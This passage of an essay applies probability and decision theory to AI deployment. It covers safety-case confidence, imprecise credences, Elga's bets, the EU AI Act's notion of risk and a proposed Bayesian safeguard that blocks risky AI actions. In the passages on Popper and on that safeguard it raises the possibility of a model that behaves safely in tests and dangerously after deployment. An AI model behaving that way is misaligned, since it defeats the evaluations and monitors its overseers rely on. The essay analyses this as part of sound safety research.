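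The same formula corrects a mistake in Bloomfield and Rushby's example about unreachable code. They multiply 99.5% by a 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If the side-claim is false, the second method may add nothing, which would still leave the 95% from testing. Including that possibility gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 99.1%. Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim leaves out the second term, so the result is a cautious lower limit, and it is misleading to compare it with the confidence from testing alone.

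### Where to set the thresholds

Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 doesn't fix how much weight of evidence is enough, so developers have to choose thresholds to suit the system and its dangers. Thresholds on probability can be justified case by case, at least once someone has decided how much doubt about the whole claim is tolerable. With a limit of 5%, the developer of the seven-day plan could allow a doubt of 2% about whether the emergency test was realistic and 0.5% about each of the other six components. These doubts add up to 5%, so the doubt about the whole claim can't exceed 5%, however the components are related. The developer should allow more doubt about the components that are harder to establish, and a reader can check the arithmetic.

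A threshold on support must also depend on the starting credence. To bring a component to 99.3%, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 142 if the assessor begins at 50%, but only about 16 if she begins at 90%. A single rule that support must be "high" would therefore be too lenient for some components and too strict for others. A safety case can't rely on a probability threshold alone either, because an assessor who began at 99.3% could meet that threshold without any evidence. A regulator who began at 50% would still be at 50% after reading such a case, and would have good reason to send it back.

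A separate minimum for support therefore has a proper purpose, which is to persuade people who don't share the developer's starting confidence. The developer can justify that minimum by naming the most sceptical starting credence the evidence is meant to overcome. It should do so before the tests, as with the choice of measure.

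## Deciding with one probability, a range or a test record

A developer with a finished safety case still has to decide whether to deploy the model. Suppose deployment gains 1 unit of value if all goes well and loses 50 in a catastrophe, while holding the model back gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, the expected value of deployment is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p

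This is positive only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%. That threshold depends only on the stakes, so if a catastrophe would lose 5,000 units instead of 50, it would fall to about 0.02%.

A developer with a single credence only has to compare it with 2%. Deployment has an expected value of 0.95 at a credence of 0.1%, −0.73 at 3.4% and −11.75 at 25%.

The standard calculus can take ignorance into account through the value of further research, but only for someone who is willing to put weights on her models. The forecaster with one well-tested model and the forecaster with three conflicting models should both hold the system back when their credence in a catastrophe is 3.4%, but they should value further research differently. Suppose a study would show whether the second forecaster's one alarming model is right. She thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is wrong, in which case her credence in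 a catastrophe would fall to 0.055% and she could deploy with an expected gain of 0.97. The study is therefore worth up to 0.65 to her. It is worth nothing to a forecaster whose estimate it could not change.

### A set of probabilities

Suppose the developer sees no good reason to choose any particular weights. She takes the 0.1% and 25% from the 2023 forecasting project as the ends of her range for this deployment, and keeps every credence function that fits her evidence and gives a probability within that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee. Each member has coherent credences and conditionalises on new evidence, and the developer believes whatever all the members agree on.

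The members disagree about deployment, since its expected value runs from −11.75 to 0.95, but fairly modest evidence could settle the matter. The most worried member gives odds of 1 to 3 on a catastrophe, and deployment breaks even at odds of 1 to 50. A finding about 17 times as probable if deployment is safe as if it is dangerous would bring every member to or below that threshold, and one about 20 times as probable if it is dangerous would bring every member to or above it. The decision-maker could never learn anything if her range ran from 0 to 100%, so she has to exclude some credences at the start. Her choice of set is another context-dependent parameter.

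One argument for using sets comes from a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". A single credence function can't explain both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set can explain them, because someone who goes by the lowest probability in the set will make both choices. That probability is 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Another explanation is that people suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds.

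### Buying and selling prices

With a set of probabilities, the developer has two prices for each bet. She will buy a ticket for at most its lowest expected value across the set and sell it for at least its highest.

| Ticket that pays $1 if there is | She buys at or below | She sells at or above |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | $0.001 | $0.25 |
| No catastrophe | $0.75 | $0.999 |

Her buying prices add up to $0.751 and her selling prices to $1.249, so nobody can make a sure profit from her by trading both tickets. She declines to trade a ticket at any price between her buying and selling prices for it. Someone with a single credence has no reason to decline, because at least one side of any bet will look acceptable to them.

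The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that buying prices are poor evidence of what someone believes, because a person might refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, whatever her credences. This is a reason not to define credences by buying prices, but the prices can still guide her choices.

Belief can serve as a buying price and Plausibility as a selling price in the same way. Suppose an analyst has a Belief of 0.3 in catastrophe and 0.4 in safety. If she buys both tickets at those prices, she pays $0.70 and receives $1, so she gains $0.30 whatever happens. If she sells both at those prices, she loses $0.30. She should sell at the Plausibilities, which are 0.6 and 0.7 and bring in $1.30.

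Numbers that don't add up to 1 are therefore harmless until someone treats them as fair prices for both buying and selling.

### Rules for choosing when the members disagree

Prices are enough to accept or reject a single bet, but a developer with several options needs a rule for comparing them. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several well-known rules, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines five. Adding two poor options to the example shows how the five differ. A limited release gains only 0.1 if all goes well and loses 10 in a catastrophe. A wasteful deployment is an ordinary one in which the developer also throws away 0.1.

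| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −11.75 | 0.95 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Limited release | −2.43 | 0.09 |
| Wasteful deployment | −11.85 | 0.85 |

| Rule | An option is permissible if | Permissible options |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | No rival has a higher worst-case expected value | Hold back |
| Γ-maximax | No rival has a higher best-case expected value | Deploy |
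| E-admissibility | It is best under at least one member | Deploy, hold back |
| Maximality | No single rival beats it under every member | Deploy, hold back, limited release |
| Interval dominance | Its best case is at least as good as every rival's worst case | All four |

Interval dominance permits even the wasteful deployment, although the ordinary one is better at every probability in the range. Maximality excludes the wasteful deployment but still permits the limited release, because no single alternative is better at every probability in the range. Full deployment is better than the limited release below about 2.2%, and holding back is better than it above about 1%. At every probability in the range, at least one of these two options is better, so E-admissibility excludes the limited release.

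Only Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax will give the developer a definite answer. Γ-maximax relies only on the most optimistic member, which is hard to defend when the possible loss is 50 times the gain. Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, is more attractive for safety, but it relies only on the most pessimistic member, however little evidence supports it.

The worst-case rule doesn't always favour holding back. Suppose that if the developer holds back, a careless rival will deploy a similar system with up to a 40% chance of losing 50. The worst-case expected value of holding back is then −20, and the rule favours deployment. Anyone who uses the rule to argue for caution has to examine the worst case of holding back as carefully as the worst case of deploying.

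### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would always have precise credences, because no rule for acting on a range of probabilities is acceptable. He admits that evidence often seems too unspecific to support a precise credence. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

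He imagines two bets on some claim, offered one right after the other. You lose $10 on Bet A if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. You win $15 on Bet B if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false. If you accept both, you gain $5 whether or not the claim is true. You know in advance that both offers are coming, and your opinion about the claim won't change in between.

Someone with a precise credence will always accept at least one bet, because A is favourable below 60% and B above 40%. Someone whose credences range from 10% to 80% may find each bet favourable at some probabilities in that range and unfavourable at others. If her decision rule lets her refuse either bet, she can refuse both and get nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

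The same thing can happen to the developer. Suppose that after she decides whether to deploy the model, she can buy insurance for 0.5. The insurance pays 51 if the model turns out to be dangerous, even if she didn't deploy it.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −50 | +1 |
| Insurance | +50.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Deployment is favourable if the developer's credence is below about 2%, and insurance is favourable if it is above about 1%, so a developer with one precise credence accepts at least one of them. If her credence instead ranges from 0.1% to 25%, E-admissibility permits her to refuse each when she considers it alone. She may therefore refuse both and forgo a certain gain of 0.5.

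Elga considers several ways to repair the permissive rules. The bettor could act on the midpoint of her range, but it would be odd to refuse a precise credence because the evidence doesn't support one and then accept a precise betting price. Refusing bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, leading her to accept B, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the claim. Or she could plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, B has the same consequences for her whether or not she has just refused A, so she has no reason to keep to the plan.

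This last reply is less convincing for an organisation than for a solitary gambler. A developer who knows that both offers are coming can choose between four complete plans. Refusing both is worse than accepting both under every member of her set of probabilities, so even E-admissibility rules it out. She can then sign both contracts at one meeting. If she didn't know about the insurance when she held the model back, she may lose the guaranteed gain, but Elga's argument doesn't cover that case because Elga assumes she knows about both offers in advance.

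Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. A developer who follows the rule and thinks ahead knows that if she deploys, she will buy the insurance, because it replaces a worst case of −11.75 with a certain 0.5. If she holds the model back, she will refuse the insurance and get 0. She therefore deploys and insures. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument does not work against the worst-case rule.

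He adds that the rule, strangely, sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by Roger White shows how. A friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He takes a claim for which your credences range from 10% to 90%, and writes whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He then tosses the coin and offers you a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before you look at the writing, every member gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet is worth 0.5. If you look and see the claim, each member's credence in heads becomes its credence in the claim, so your range for heads is now 10% to 90%. If you see the negation, you get the same range. Either way, the bet's worst-case value is now −0.7, so you refuse it. Under the rule, it would therefore be worth paying up to 0.5 not to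 look.

Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation. It is awkward for a rule meant to make AI safer, because such a rule should not lead evaluators to pay to avoid test results. Someone who maximises expected value with a single credence never has a reason to pay to avoid evidence, provided the evidence has no effects beyond informing them.

Others reject Elga's claim that refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler points out that Elga supports the claim only by inviting the reader to agree with it. He also proves that at least one imprecise rule satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, although the most permissive rules still violate it. Roberts thinks people can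 avoid Elga's argument by treating an imprecise credence as a vague one (*Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, 2013).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more basic reply that a set of probabilities could still correctly model what someone believes even if every decision rule for it had problems. People who can't compare two careers face similar trouble with sequences of choices, but this doesn't show that every pair of careers is comparable. So Elga's argument is a good reason to consider related decisions together, but it doesn't show that the developer must have a precise credence in catastrophe.

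### Acting on the best-tested theory

For people who would rather not assign probabilities to theories, Popper's advice was to rely, when they have to act, on the theory that has best survived severe testing, although nothing guarantees that it will pass future tests.

This advice leaves the stakes out of the deployment decision. Suppose "the model is safe" is the best-corroborated hypothesis on the developer's list. If she acts as though it were true, she will deploy whether a catastrophe would lose 50 units or 50 million. A developer who is 97% confident that the model is safe, and certain that an unsafe one would cause a catastrophe, would hold the model back because her 3% probability of catastrophe is above the threshold.

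A follower of Popper could reply that she should instead test the hypothesis that the risk is below 1/51, so that the stakes determine what she tests. By Mayo's measure, this hypothesis would pass with a severity of 0.95 only after 152 independent trials without a catastrophe. Using real deployments as trials would expose people to the danger she is trying to assess. She could use simulations, but she would then have to assume that real deployments resemble them.

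That assumption is the main problem with the advice. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that if corroboration only measures a theory's past performance, it gives no reason to prefer that theory's predictions about the future. "The model behaves safely everywhere" and "the model behaves safely in tests and dangerously after deployment" both fit a clean test record. Dangerous behaviour in a test would refute either hypothesis, so passing the tests counts in favour of both. To prefer the first, the developer needs an inductive assumption, such as that behaviour in tests is a good guide to behaviour in use.

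Popper could say that we have to act on something, and that it is better to use a theory people have criticised than one they haven't. This is sensible advice about how to run an inquiry, but it doesn't explain why past criticism should make future success more likely. If past criticism does make success more likely, corroboration is evidence about the future, which Popper denied.

Bayesians need an inductive assumption too. After 100 deployments without a catastrophe, a developer who uses Carnap's rule would go ahead with the next one if she had chosen λ = 0.2, but not λ = 20. The Bayesian's advantage is that she states her assumption as a number, so a reader who disagrees can change it and see whether the decision changes.

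### The EU's definition of risk

Regulators also have to turn probabilities into decisions. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that this definition leaves much open.

The probability of catastrophe depends on whether the event is a single use or a year of use. Suppose each use of a system has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and people use it 100 million times a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about 9.5%. Both numbers are coherent and describe the same system, but a provider could report the risk per use as negligible, while the yearly risk is well above 2%. If the gain of 1 and the loss of 50 apply to a year of deployment, the risk per use would have to be below about one in five billion.

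Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient interpretation of probability "risk hacking". In their example, a provider who estimates probability by the frequency of observed harm has a reason to collect little data, since no observed harm means an estimate of 0. The Act leaves many risk assessments to providers and deployers, and the European Commission has not given them a method of calculation. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which makes it harder to rely on a convenient one and takes little extra work when the figures are already available.

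"Combination" is also ambiguous. The obvious reading is expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. A 0.1% chance of losing 50 units and a 50% chance of losing 0.1 units both have an expected harm of 0.05, so a regulator who used only expected harm would treat them alike. A severity-first regulator would first ask how bad the harm could be, then estimate probabilities only for systems that could do serious harm.

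Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies an approach that puts severity first and also balances benefits and regulatory costs. The Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, and this ban doesn't depend on estimating how likely harm is. For many other uses, the Act starts from a list of areas where harm could be serious, and a provider can then argue that its system poses no significant risk.

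The first step of a severity-first procedure determines which systems deserve a closer look. It assigns no probabilities, so the procedure doesn't violate the probability axioms. If regulators also used this step to make the final decision, they might ban a very beneficial system over a harm that was serious but almost impossible.

### A low bar for investigating large harms

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) similarly argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He says that hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful, and he wants people to treat warnings about AI the same way.

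The deployment example shows why a developer should investigate at a lower probability of catastrophe than would justify holding back. Suppose an investigation involves a loss of 0.01, would detect a dangerous model half the time and would never raise a false alarm. It would prevent an expected loss of 25p, so it is worth doing if p is above 0.04%. A developer whose credence in catastrophe is 0.1% should therefore investigate, even though she will deploy if the investigation finds nothing. She can reach this conclusion with a single credence and ordinary expected value.

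Price places the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Both positions can be right if Price is discussing whether to investigate, and Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing whether to impose restrictions.

Price also offers commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. In the terms of the example, 1 in 10 million is the right threshold if the loss is about 10 million times the gain. The limit also depends heavily on whether the AI equivalent of a flight is, say, a conversation, a model or a year.

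The principle faces an objection called Pascal's mugging. If a large enough harm justifies attention at any probability, someone can demand attention for anything by claiming that the harm would be enormous. Price calls this a reasonable point but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That answers the objection for anyone who trusts those probabilities at least roughly, but not for someone who thinks nobody has justified them.

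Investigation also takes attention from other problems. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the debate about misaligned AI has diverted time from the more obvious ways people could misuse these tools. It recommends examining the actual pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. Price thinks research on near-term and long-term risks should go together. His principle still gives no reason to spend more on the largest claimed harm if investigating a smaller one would prevent more damage.

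### The most cautious plausible theory

Under the worst-case rule, a pessimistic view still counts even when the evidence has almost refuted it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard that uses the evidence to select which pessimistic views to take into account. Before an AI system acts, the safeguard would estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm and block the action if that limit was too high.

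The method starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior, updates them by Bayes' theorem, and ranks them from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, which is its own probability plus those of all the theories ranked above it. The upper limit is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives.

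Here is how this would work for the deployment decision, with invented theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of catastrophe | Fraction of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 1% | 0.26 |
| C | 0.05 | 25% | 0.05 |

The average chance of catastrophe is 1.57%, so an ordinary Bayesian would deploy, with an expected gain of 0.2. The safeguard also permits deployment if α is 0.1, because theory C is then excluded and the upper limit is 1%. If α is 0.04, theory C is included, the upper limit is 25%, and the safeguard blocks deployment.

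The developer can't choose α freely if she wants a guarantee about the true risk. The true theory rarely loses much of its probability, because it produces the data. The chance that its probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues use this to prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, that theory will stay in the plausible set throughout with a probability of at least 1 − δ. While it stays there, the upper limit is at least as high as the true risk. For 95% confidence and a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, α must be below 0.005, and the safeguard would then block this deployment because of theory C.

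They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging process. The safeguard multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it gives, and uses the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, that theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. In the example, the safeguard would choose C, whose product is 0.0125, and block deployment. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and the authors consider the assumption of an unchanging process unrealistic.

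They tested both versions in a simulated game. A player could choose from ten actions with uncertain rewards, and the game exploded if a reward was too large. With a very small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a safeguard that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better on safety and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious theory is a better guide in practice, at least in a game this simple.

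In the game, a player who took 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, would have about a 93% chance of causing at least one. A safeguard that checks each action separately would need a far lower limit per action to keep the total risk below 2%.

Bengio and colleagues' method is consistent with the probability calculus, since the plausible set comes from coherent credences and α only affects how the safeguard uses them. The hardest condition to meet is that the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. If no theory on the list allows for a model that behaves well in tests and badly after deployment, lowering α will not add such a theory to the plausible set.
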